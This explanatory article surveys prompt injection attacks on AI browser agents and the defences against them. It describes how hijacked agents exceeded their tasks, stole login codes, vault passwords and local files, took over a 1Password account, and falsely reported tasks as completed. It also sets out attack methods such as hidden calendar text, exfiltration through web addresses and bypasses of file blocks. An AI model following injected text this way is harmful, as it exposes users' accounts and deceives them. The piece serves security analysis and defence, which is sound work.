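As NIST explains, typing in any of these codes does not tie it to the session in which the person is logging in. The site can check that the code is correct, but not who read it or on which computer, so an impostor can use it to log in. Each code works only once, so the theft fails if the real user enters the code first, but a user waiting for a summary does not know there is a code to enter.

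### Saved passwords and fake login pages

A stolen password works repeatedly until the user changes it. Browsers and password managers normally offer to fill in a saved password only on the site it belongs to, which keeps it away from fake sites. Once the password is filled in, some agents can read it even though the field shows only dots.

This protection does not help if the user has given the agent a password as part of a task. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a malicious page could obtain private information that an agent already had. They copied 80 real web pages, in areas such as travel and shopping, and added a pop-up to each. The pop-up presented logging in as necessary and had a login button and a close button. The login button led to a fake login page with a description that matched the copied site.

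The attacker in this experiment did not know what the user had asked for, so the pop-up text had to work for any task. GPT-4o wrote the text based on each page's content. Two models then predicted whether an agent would go to the login button. One of them was given a reminder to avoid suspicious instructions. If both predicted that the agent would go to the button, the researchers used the text. Otherwise, GPT-4o revised it and the models predicted again.

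The researchers ran the attack on 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information. They first tested four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2) in one agent program, Browser Use. On average, the agents clicked the fake login button in 93% of tasks and entered the private information in 86%. They then tested GPT-4o in three agent programs. The average success rate was 79%, ranging from 68% to 89%.

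With Browser Use, the attack succeeded at least once in up to nine attempts on each of the 80 pages, whichever model was used.

The models differed mainly in what they did after clicking. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 usually completed the form, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often left it unfinished or returned to the original task. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents that are better at completing tasks may also complete more of the attacker's.

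The experiment made the theft easier by putting the made-up private information in the agents' background instructions, so they did not have to find it in a mailbox or a vault. The models tested are also well behind those in current products. Guo and colleagues report that existing defences reduced the leaks without eliminating them, but give no figures for the reduction.

A password manager that checks a site's address would have left the fake forms empty. No such check applies to a password in the agent's context, so the agent can type it into any page. Putting a password in the task is therefore risky, even if the user trusts every site the agent is supposed to visit.

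Files and code repositories can also contain credentials. LayerX's BioShocking test took credentials from a repository. According to SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials*, OpenAI later patched the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity ignored the report, and the other three vendors never responded.

### A calendar invitation that exposed local files

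On 3 March 2026, Zenity (2026) disclosed a family of attacks on AI browsers called PleaseFix. Two of them targeted Comet and began with a calendar invitation. The invitation had ordinary meeting details at the top and instructions for the agent below a long gap that few people would scroll past. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent read the whole description.

Zenity calls these attacks "zero-click" because the user did not have to click on anything malicious. The user did have to ask the agent to handle the invitation, which is about as ordinary as asking for a summary.

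The first attack in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* series stole a file from the user's computer. Comet's agent could open local files as well as web pages. The invitation sent the agent to a website with further instructions, which led it to the computer's folders. There it found and read a file of dummy credentials, then sent the contents to the researchers' server as part of a web address. In one version, Comet displayed a warning, but only after it had sent the data. When the agent worked in the background, no warning appeared.

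The researchers sent the invitation between two of their own accounts and revised it until it worked reliably. They did not publish a success rate. An attacker could practise the same way and then send the victim a single invitation.

Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 22 October 2025. Perplexity treated it as critical and changed Comet's code so that the agent could not open local files, regardless of the model's output. In January 2026 the researchers bypassed the first version of this block by changing the address prefix. Perplexity issued another patch, and Zenity Labs confirmed on 13 February that it worked. Zenity later described a second bypass, which used a suffix.

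To be reliable, such a block has to cover every form of address that leads to the same file.

### An unlocked password vault

The second attack in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* series targeted 1Password, a password manager that had announced a partnership with Perplexity in September 2025. In that announcement, 1Password said filling in a credential should depend on an explicit action by the user. The attack largely avoided that safeguard because the agent could read the password on 1Password's own website, without 1Password filling it in.

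To log in to 1Password on a new device, a user needs both the account password and a Secret Key, a long random value that the user's device generates. But once the user unlocks the 1Password browser extension, it can automatically sign the browser in to the 1Password website. In the researchers' tests, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default.

The invitation sent Comet's agent to this website. The agent searched the vault, opened an item and clicked to reveal the password. It then sent the username and password to the researchers' server by opening a web address that contained them. It returned to the calendar and reported that it had completed the task.

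In a second version, the agent took over the whole 1Password account. It started a password change, used the extension to fill in the current password, and set a new one that the attacker knew. It then collected the email address and Secret Key from the recovery document that 1Password offers after the change and sent them to the attacker, who then had everything needed to log in from another computer.

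According to Zenity Labs, two-factor authentication on the 1Password account would have stopped that login. Single sign-on, in which an employer's system controls access, would have stopped the agent from changing the password without an administrator's approval. Neither would have stopped the agent from reading passwords in the open vault and sending them out one by one.

The researchers reported this attack to both companies on 3 November 2025. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that the attack was not a vulnerability in its product. In *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) call it an "ecosystem-level risk" and point out that the agent did not break 1Password's encryption or bypass its login.

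They also list several limits on what an agent can do. The extension fills in a login only on a matching site, handles one item at a time, and cannot be used while locked. The matching-site rule did not protect the stolen password, because the agent read it on the 1Password website. Handling one item at a time slows a thief down, but an agent can repeat the steps.

On 30 January 2026, 1Password introduced a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to its website. Users can also set the extension to prompt them before it fills in a login. Zenity Labs says both settings together would have prevented the attack, but users had to change them themselves.

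On 13 February, Perplexity announced that it had improved Comet's detection of prompt injection, made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation, and let users block the agent on sites of their choice. Zenity Labs considers the site block the strongest of these changes because it works regardless of what the model has read. The block would have prevented the attack if the user had added 1Password, which was not on the list by default.

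1Password's encryption held, as the company says, but users who installed both products and kept the default settings were still exposed. Few people would know to look for a setting that stops one product from opening the other.

### Session cookies

A session cookie lets anyone who has it skip the login, including the second proof of identity. NIST recommends that sites mark these cookies as unavailable to JavaScript so that scripts in the page cannot read them. The cookies also do not appear in the page's text or structure, but an agent may have other tools that can reach them. Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension* reports Zenity's warning that the extension could expose login tokens, which serve the same purpose as session cookies.

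A newer technique called device-bound session credentials ties a session to a cryptographic key on the user's device. The browser must prove it holds the key, so a copied cookie is of little use on another computer.

An attacker who controls the agent does not need the cookie, because the agent already runs in a browser that has both the cookie and the key. Shorter sessions would help a little. For accounts that require two proofs of identity, NIST recommends ending a session within 24 hours, or after an hour without activity. But the agent's own actions would normally count as activity and could keep the session open.

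### Passkeys

When a user creates a passkey for a site, their device or password manager generates two related keys. It gives the site the public key and keeps the private key. A login then works like this:

1. The site sends the browser a random value, called a challenge.
2. The browser offers only passkeys that belong to the site's domain, and records the origin of the page.
3. The user approves the login, usually with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
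4. The device signs data that include the challenge and the origin, using the private key.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it sent and that the origin is its own.

A passkey's private key does not appear in the page or the mailbox, so an agent cannot copy it into a Reddit comment. The signature the key produces at login cannot be reused, because the site sends a different challenge each time. A fake site has the wrong domain, so the browser does not offer the passkey there.

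NIST defines phishing resistance as the ability to keep login secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in. This protection is particularly useful with agents, since those in the LoginTrap experiment were not vigilant. Sites that follow NIST's guidelines must offer at least one phishing-resistant option wherever they require two proofs of identity, and US federal agencies must require their staff to use one.

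In principle, an attacker could get past the origin check by using an agent that can run JavaScript on the real site. The agent could ask the user's device to sign a challenge from the attacker's own login attempt, and the check would pass because the request would come from the real page. The user would still have to approve the login, but might do so if they thought the agent needed it for their task.

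Many passkeys synchronise between a user's devices. NIST accepts synchronised passkeys for most purposes but not at its highest security level, because software can copy the private key. Password managers can store passkeys too, so an attacker who took over an entire vault, as in Zenity's second attack on 1Password, could presumably use any passkeys in it.

### What a passkey leaves open

A passkey protects the login, but a hijacked agent often starts working after the user has logged in. If the victim in the Comet demonstration had used a passkey for Gmail, the agent could still have opened the mailbox and read the login code from Perplexity.

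An attacker may not need to steal a credential. Zenity's attack on Claude's extension shared the victim's entire Google Drive with an outside account. In another attack, Atlas added the attacker to a private GitHub repository. The attacker could then use their own login, so the victim would have to find and remove that permission, because changing a password would not be enough.

Account recovery can also undo the benefit of a passkey. If Perplexity had offered passkeys but still accepted emailed codes, the attacker could have ignored the passkey and requested a code. Wang, Arora and Reiter's survey of major sites suggests that this kind of weakness is common.

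NIST sets a stricter standard for accounts with two proofs of identity. To recover such an account, a person must do one of the following:

- provide two recovery codes from different methods, such as one sent by email and one printed when the account was set up;
- provide one recovery code and another proof of identity already linked to the account;
- repeat the original identity check, if there was one.

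An agent with access only to the mailbox would fail all three, unless the user kept the printed code in their email. But most commercial sites are free to accept weaker proof.

### Filling in passwords that the model cannot read

If an agent has to log in somewhere, the user can give it the password or stop and log in themselves. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) describes a third option, which their company launched on 16 July 2026. It lets Claude request a login from 1Password without receiving the password.

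According to 1Password's description of the process, Claude names the site and may give a reason. The 1Password desktop app then prompts the user to approve the suggested login, choose another or refuse. If they approve, the browser extension fills in the form, but only if the page matches a website saved with that login.

Claude stops reading the page while this happens. The extension submits the form and checks whether the submission worked. If not, it clears the password from the page before Claude resumes. Claude sees the name of the login, the username, the saved websites and whether the attempt succeeded. Anthropic likewise states that the password and any one-time code never enter Claude's context or memory, or the company's systems.

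This would defeat the fake forms in LoginTrap, unless the user had also typed the password into the task. It should also make attacks like the one on Comet's vault harder. According to 1Password, its extension locks down whenever Claude takes control of the browser, even if the user has not connected the two products, so Claude can reach only the logins the user has approved.

Injected instructions could still make Claude request a login that the task does not require. The user would see a prompt, which would look odd after a request for a summary but would be easier to miss in a longer task with several logins.

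1Password lists a compromised computer among the risks it accepts, along with scripts on the destination site, which can read a password once it is in the form. 1Password also has to trust the Claude app to identify its own sessions accurately. It does not control what Claude does on the site after logging in, so an attacker could still misuse the account.

The product requires a Mac, does not support passkeys, and may not work with buttons such as "Sign in with Google". It can fill in only the one-time codes that 1Password generates from a key in the vault, so it does not protect codes that a site sends by email.

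## Training models to resist injected text, and detecting it

Any agent that can open a user's mailbox can read a login code sent by email. One way to protect the code is to stop the agent from acting on instructions in a page. Developers can mark page text as untrusted, train the model to prioritize the user's request, or run a separate detector for injections. Each of these lowers the attack success rate, and by 2026 some measured rates were very low. But if an injection still gets through, the agent can still open the mailbox.

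### Marking page text as untrusted

Marking changes only the model's input. The browser puts markers before and after the page's text and adds a standing instruction to treat everything between the markers as material to summarise, never as a command.

An attacker who knows the closing marker can copy it into the page, so that the words after it seem to come from the user or the developer. Developers can prevent this by choosing a new random marker for each request. They can also alter the page's text, for instance by putting an unusual character between words, so that all of it looks different from the user's request. The model can usually still read the altered text, although heavy changes may make its summaries worse.

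Markers can't force the model to treat the page's text differently, which is why Willison doubted Brave's proposal to separate that text from the user's instructions. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) later attacked agents in simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Defences written into the prompt reduced the attacks' success rate, but sophisticated attacks still worked. The success rate was about 25% against Claude Code, the most robust agent they tested, and reached 55.7% against agents built with Google's development kit. The tests used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are now well behind the best.

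The browser also has to identify which text to mark. A web page often combines the site's own text with advertisements, comments and embedded services. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, examined 1,270 real web pages and found that browsers' standard method attributes 58.7% of third-party elements to the site. A browser that used this method to mark only outside content would leave those elements unmarked. Iqbal also cites a test of Untrusted Content Masking, a defence that restricts the labelled regions of a page. In that test, a single wrongly labelled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%.

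When summarizing, the browser can avoid this problem by marking the whole page. That works less well when the agent has to fill in a form or move through several pages, because it needs to follow some of the page's directions.

### Training the model to put the user first

Training can make a model give the markers more weight. Developers produce examples in which text on a page conflicts with the user's request, and reward the model for following the user. Researchers often use the term "instruction hierarchy" for the ranking behind this training, which usually puts the developer's standing instructions first, the user's request second, and text from web pages and tools last. After enough examples, the model tends to keep summarizing when a page contains instructions to do something else.

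Training a model to rank the user's instructions above page text helps most when the two obviously conflict. But many directions on a page are legitimate, such as a link to the second half of an article, so the model has to judge whether following them serves the user's request. In Trail of Bits' audit of Comet, the injected text made the user's emails look like a missing part of the page. A model that put the user's instructions first could still have fetched the emails, because they seemed to help with the summary.

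A page can also mislead an agent without containing any command. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers told Comet to order an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. Comet sometimes entered the user's stored address and payment card and placed the order in seconds, without checking with the user first. The user had asked for a purchase and the page offered one, so there was no conflict for the ranking to resolve.

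### Training against automated attackers

Handwritten examples cover only the attacks that somebody has thought of. Developers can find more with an automated attacker, which is usually another language model. The attacker writes an injection, the developers run the agent on a page that contains it, and a checker records whether the agent followed it. The attacker uses the result to write a better version. The developers train the agent's model to ignore the injections that worked, then run the attacker again on the new model.

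Anthropic tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and ideas from human testers.

This kind of training prepares a model for attacks like those the automated attacker finds, but it may not help against others. The fake warning in Trail of Bits' audit, for example, worked only while it contained accidental misspellings. LayerX's BioShocking attack presented the theft as part of a game, and a model that had learned to ignore thousands of fake system messages might still have complied. Attackers can also run the same kind of search against a finished product, as Wang and colleagues did with BrowserOS.

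In December 2025, while hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection, OpenAI conceded that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Iqbal). It compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which persist although people have learned to recognise many of them. The comparison is reasonable, but it understates how easily an injection can be reused. An attacker who finds an injection that works on one copy of a model can try it on every other copy, whereas a scammer usually has to persuade each victim individually.

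### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for browser use. In its 2025 test, an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the company measured the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
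| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the safeguards around the model. Improving them reduced the rate by about 80% or more for every model, while switching from Sonnet 4.5 to the more robust Opus 4.5 reduced it by less than half.

By July 2026, Anthropic had a new test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts in each. It published the results in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks released with the model. The attacks came from professional testers, and Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent would always see the injected text. The figures here are for models that reason in writing before they act.

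| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Auto mode combines a detector that checks incoming text with a second model that can block the agent's actions. The "no safeguards" columns cover the model alone, which Claude Cowork users never encounter because the product always runs at least the detector.

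These rates can't be compared with those from 2025. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5, but its rate without safeguards was about four times as high, probably because the attacks in the new test were better. The results also suggest that more capable models aren't reliably more resistant. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models that summer, was far easier to attack than Sonnet 5.

Opus 4.8 failed in 81 scenarios without auto mode and in one with it. The Decoder called the result for Opus 5 "a big deal", given OpenAI's view that the problem may never be fully solved.

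Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.23% at the usual 95% confidence level, if the attempts were independent. But the ten attempts at each scenario are probably not independent, and counting only the 129 scenarios raises that limit to about 2.3%.

A more serious limitation is that testers developed the browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on newer models, according to its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. An attacker who works directly against the current model and its safeguards may succeed more often.

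A success rate measured with one set of attacks can be a poor guide to how often an attack written for a specific target will succeed. Some evidence of this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A test that Anthropic commissioned, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, found an attack success rate of 0.00% for Opus 5 in auto mode. But the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports 60–80% success against the same model and mode, in a small sample, with an attack that began with a request to summarise a website. That figure does not apply to browsers, because a programming tool gives an attacker different opportunities.

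### Comparisons between companies

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that covers several companies' models, which it built with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and model developers. The attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to make agents leak data, destroy it or spend money. Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on several models. The tasks involve programming, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen, so the benchmark does not test browsers specifically.

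Anthropic published results in both its July and September system cards. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | Version of the test | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The strongest model from another company in September was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

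Opus 5's rate more than doubled between July and September, after the test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. A low rate on such a benchmark therefore depends partly on which attacks it includes. Fable 5.1's remaining failures were mostly in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the part of the test most like a browser agent's work. The rate on those tasks was 4.1% after 15 attempts.

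Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result of this comparison, but the method does not seem to favour it. Anthropic's models ran without their special protections against prompt injection, while other companies' models ran through their public services, which may include such protections. The benchmark does not cover protections added in finished products, such as OpenAI's check on the web addresses that ChatGPT opens.

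Newer models have come out since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its prompt injection tests. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported an improvement in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5. In November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the Mythos 5.2 system card, which also has a section on prompt injection. The September figures therefore describe an earlier generation of models.

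### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once, so even a 1% success rate per attempt can leave a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For p = 0.001 and the same number of attempts, it is about 10%.

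Measured rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

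The rates rise slowly because some attacks nearly always fail while others often work. In the browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios. All of the successes, about 48, came from those 11 scenarios, where attacks worked more than 40% of the time. If every attempt had had the same 3.70% chance of success, ten attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 40 scenarios.

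A low average success rate means that many attacks on users fail, but the average may include an injection that works reliably. An attacker who can test injections in advance, as Zenity Labs did with its calendar invitations, could find and use it.

If an injected comment works on 1% of visits, and 10,000 people with suitable accounts ask for a summary of the page, the attacker can expect about 100 login codes, whether or not the outcomes of the visits are independent.

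### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that examines a page before the agent acts on it. It is typically a language model trained on pages with and without injections, and it outputs either a verdict or a score. If the score is above a threshold, the browser can block the page, remove the suspicious passage or warn the user. A lower threshold catches more injections but flags more harmless pages.

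Perplexity developed BrowseSafe, a detector for AI browsers. Wang and colleagues tested it and four other detectors on SOPBench, using 100 pages with injections and 100 clean pages for each of five sites: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the five sites.

| Detector | Pages with injections that it missed | Clean pages that it flagged |
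|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 41–64% | 7–39% |
| WebSentinel | 0–1% | 6–44% |
| WARD | 0–2% | 26–47% |
| PromptArmor | 0–18% | 12–44% |
| DataSentinel | 27–100% | 0–85% |

BrowseSafe missed 61% of the injections on Reddit pages, which Brave used in its demonstration, and flagged 35% of the clean ones. WebSentinel caught every injection there but flagged 27% of the clean pages. DataSentinel, a general detector not designed for browsers, missed every injection on X and Discord. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the five is a dependable defence.

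The exact rates are uncertain because the clean pages came from real websites, while the pages with injections appear to have been mostly synthetic. A detector may therefore have responded partly to other differences between the two groups. The test also did not measure how well Comet resists attacks, since a browser can combine a detector with other protections.

Injected text is hard to detect partly because ordinary pages are full of instructions. A GitHub issue may contain commands to run, and a form has directions for completing it. Conversely, the injected text in Trail of Bits' redirect to Gmail didn't need to mention email. A detector also can't prevent the leaks that Wang and colleagues found occurring without an attacker, because those leaks involve no injection.

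### False alarms

Because malicious pages are rare, false alarms are a bigger problem than the table suggests. Suppose one page in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector catches every malicious page but also flags 6% of clean ones, WebSentinel's best result. It would raise about 6,000 false alarms (99,999 × 0.06) for every true one.

The assumed rate is plausible, because Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one page in 120,000, and hardly any of those were meant to steal data.

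Someone who summarised ten pages a day would see about four false alarms a week and one true alarm in 27 years. If the browser blocked every flagged page, they would probably switch the detector off. If it asked for permission instead, they would soon learn to click through the warning. For even half of the alarms to be true, the detector could flag no more than about one clean page in 100,000.

Developers can make false alarms less disruptive by having the browser respond less drastically to alarms. For example, the browser might let the agent finish the summary but stop it from opening other sites. It could also run a strict detector only when the agent is about to do more than write a summary. Most summaries need no further action, so false alarms would interrupt far fewer people.

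Anthropic's own detectors, which it calls probes, inspect what the agent's tools return, such as the text of a page, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In Anthropic's tests with Shade in July, the probes reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% in programming, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% when the model operated a computer through its screen. The tests did not measure how often the probes flag harmless text.

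### Whether a low rate is enough

Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real attacks. The attackers in its Shade tests get many attempts and can prepare on the same scenarios, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. An attack on auto mode also has to get past the detector and the check on actions. On this view, attacks become harder and less worthwhile as their success rate falls, even if it never reaches zero.

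Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, takes the opposite view and considers even a 1% rate an unacceptable risk for an agent with full access to a user's email, bank and work accounts. Vardanyan argues that filters make attacks less likely but do not eliminate any type of attack, and recommends specialised, restricted agents over general ones. Vardanyan founded a company that makes a browser agent, but the argument does not depend on that commercial interest, and Iqbal reaches a similar conclusion from academic research.

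The disagreement is partly about whether to count the risk to one user or to all users. Suppose again that one page in 100,000 is malicious and that an attack succeeds 1% of the time. Each summary then has a one-in-ten-million chance of leading to a theft. Someone who requests ten summaries a day would have a theft about once every 2,700 years on average. But if 100 million people used their browsers this way, attackers would steal from about 100 of them every day. Reducing the success rate to 0.1% would prevent about 90 of those daily thefts and leave about ten.

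The calculation applies only to people who come across malicious pages by chance. An attacker who wants a particular person's login code can send that person an email or a calendar invitation, or comment on a page they are likely to read. The rarity of malicious pages does not protect that person, and the attacker can choose an injection that has already worked on the same browser. Here too, the attacker benefits from being able to try repeatedly with little effort.

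The critics have the stronger case when a mailbox can be used to reset the user's other passwords. Training and detectors are worth having because they stop most attacks with little inconvenience to the user, but they rely on a model's judgement of text an attacker wrote. Iqbal therefore argues that ordinary program code should make the final check, because no wording on a page can change its rules.

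## Limiting what the agent may reach and do

A browser's own code can withhold tools from the model, keep the agent away from the user's logins, or block certain sites. It can also check each action before carrying it out, although current products mostly leave that check to a second model or the user.

In the Comet theft, the agent read the user's email address on Perplexity's account page, requested a code through Perplexity's login form, read the code in Gmail and posted the address and the code on Reddit. A control that reliably blocked any one of these steps would have prevented the theft as Brave demonstrated it.

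### Firefox's summary button

Firefox's summary button has the narrowest design. Mozilla's *Access AI chatbots in Firefox* explains that the user picks another company's chatbot, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Copilot, and Firefox opens it in a sidebar. When the user clicks "Summarize page", Firefox sends the chatbot the page's title, its content and a fixed instruction to write a concise summary. Firefox gives the chatbot no way to click, type or open pages in the browser.

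This design would have stopped the Comet attack at its first step. The chatbot might have received the Reddit comment and tried to obey it, but it could not have opened Perplexity's account page as the user, filled in the login form or posted a reply.

However, the chatbot may have tools that Firefox did not give it. Copilot, for example, can fetch web pages, and users can connect it to their email. Insinuator's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes how the security company ERNW used both abilities in October 2025 to steal a login code through Firefox's summary button. The researchers put their instructions in a web page's title, because Firefox copied the whole title into the prompt but only part of the page's text. The browser tab showed only the first few words of the title, and the chat window showed only the end of the prompt, so the user would have seen nothing unusual. Copilot found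 a travel site's latest verification code in the user's email and sent it to the researchers' server by fetching a web address that contained the code.

The free version of Copilot could retrieve only the subject, sender and time of each email. That was still enough to steal a one-time password if the site put it in the subject line, as some do.

According to ERNW, chatbot makers probably treat text from web pages and emails as suspect but trust the user's own message. Firefox had put the attacker's title inside the user's message, so the chatbot's protections probably did not apply to it. The chatbot still could not fill in a login form, so to get a fresh code for a particular account, an attacker would have had to request it themselves, which requires the user's email address.

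Mozilla has since limited the length of the title. ERNW thinks this makes a successful attack very unlikely, but points out that Firefox still puts outside text into a message sent in the user's name.

In the bug report *are Firefox AI summaries vulnerable to prompt injection?*, Mozilla's developers discussed a stronger fix, which was to run summaries outside the user's logged-in session so that an injection would have no personal data to take. One commenter expected little more than pranks, since a page could only change the text of its own summary. A later comment described injections that made chatbots open outside sites and store data in the user's personal memory. A developer revised the fix to run summaries outside the session, but the description of the final change, released in Firefox 148, mentions only removing fake markers and cleaning up the prompt.

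Even a chatbot with no connected accounts can mislead the user. The security company Permiso used Firefox's summary feature to influence ChatGPT's answer, which appeared with working links and images. An attacker could make such a link point to a fake login page, though the user would still have to click it and enter the password.

Firefox also has an optional beta feature called Smart Window, which includes an assistant run by Mozilla. According to Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window*, the assistant cannot click buttons, fill in forms or sign the user in to sites, so it could not have carried out the Comet theft either. It can read the current page, any tabs the user points to, and browsing history the user asks about. It also searches the web without being asked when it needs more information, and an injection might send data out in the search terms. Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe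 and private* describes a partial safeguard in which Firefox labels conversations that involve untrusted content or private data and restricts some of the assistant's actions accordingly.

### A firewall for forms

An agent that books flights or fills shopping carts needs to use forms, so its developers cannot simply remove that ability. Mozilla faced this problem with Tabstack, a cloud service that developers use to run web agents. In May 2026 Brave's researchers asked Tabstack to summarise a page containing invisible instructions. According to Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, the agent opened a form on another site, entered its conversation history and submitted it instead of writing the summary.

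Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* describes the repair, which Brave tested and confirmed on 1 June. Mozilla assumed that injections would still fool the model occasionally, so it added a firewall between the model's decisions and the browser. For each form field, the firewall checks the field's type, where the value came from and whether a person has approved it, rather than looking for suspicious wording.

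The agent can fill in search boxes and date pickers freely, but it needs approval to fill in free-text or sensitive fields. It can submit even a search only to the current page's host, because an attacker can label any field as a search box.

This firewall would probably have stopped the Comet theft at Perplexity's login form, where the agent had to enter an email address that nobody had approved. It might not have stopped the reply on Reddit, because Mozilla treats the starting address that a developer supplies as consent to interact with that site, and the Comet theft began and ended on Reddit. The firewall also covers only forms, so an agent could still leak a secret in a web address unless another control prevented it.

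Developers can list sites they trust or switch the firewall off. When the firewall blocks an action, Tabstack's command-line program shows the user how to proceed but hides this message from the model, because an injection could otherwise make the agent persuade the user to disable the firewall.

### A separate browser profile

Brave's own agent, called AI browsing, can click and type on websites but does not use the user's everyday logins. When the user enables the feature, Brave creates a new browser profile with its own cookies, cache and site data, and the agent works only in that profile.

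In a new profile of this kind, the Comet attack would have failed at the first step, because the user would not have been logged in to Perplexity. Gmail would have shown a login page instead of the user's mail, and the agent would have had no Reddit account from which to post the reply. This protection holds even if the agent follows every injected instruction, because the profile contains no cookies for the user's accounts.

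The agent also cannot do anything useful in those accounts, such as finding a booking in the user's email, replying to a message or checking an order. Most of the uses Brave suggests, such as comparing prices, checking facts and looking for discount codes, do not require an account. The agent can fill a shopping cart, but the cart normally exists only in the separate profile, so the user has to pay from there.

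Users can restore these abilities by logging in to sites in the agent's profile, but doing so also restores the risk. According to Brave's help page, the profile and its data remain after the user closes the window. Someone who signs in to Gmail for one task may therefore give the agent access to their mailbox during later tasks too, until they sign out or delete the data.

Brave also blocks the agent from the browser's settings, unencrypted pages, Chrome's extension store and sites that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as dangerous. None of these restrictions would have affected the Comet theft, which used only Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail.

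AI browsing has been available in all of Brave's release channels since May 2026. It is off by default, and users enable it through an experimental setting.

### Logged-out modes and blocked sites

ChatGPT Atlas offered a similar choice within one browser, since its agent could work with or without the user's logins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that the logged-in setting stayed on once the user had enabled it. A user who gave the agent access to their accounts for one task could easily have left that access on when they next asked for a summary.

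An agent that controls a browser on its provider's servers may face few restrictions once the user has signed in to a site there. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser. They found no way to set permissions for that browser, and ChatGPT opened Gmail there without requesting the user's approval. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT needed approval for the same kind of access.

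Another option lets the agent use most of the user's logins but blocks certain sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner report that Anthropic prevents Claude for Chrome from opening some sensitive sites, such as banks. Blocking Gmail would have stopped the Comet theft at the third step, but blocking banks would not have stopped it. With Gmail blocked, the agent could still have posted the user's email address on Reddit, but not the one-time password.

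Email is a strong candidate for any such list because a mailbox can give access to many other accounts. But handling email is also an obvious job for an agent, so many users would probably remove the block.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Chrome's agent works in the user's own browser and can use the user's logins. To reduce the risk, Google tries to limit the agent to the sites that each task requires. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a system called Agent Origin Sets, which keeps two lists of origins for each session:

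- read-only origins, whose content Chrome may give to the model;
- read-writable origins, where the agent may also click and type.

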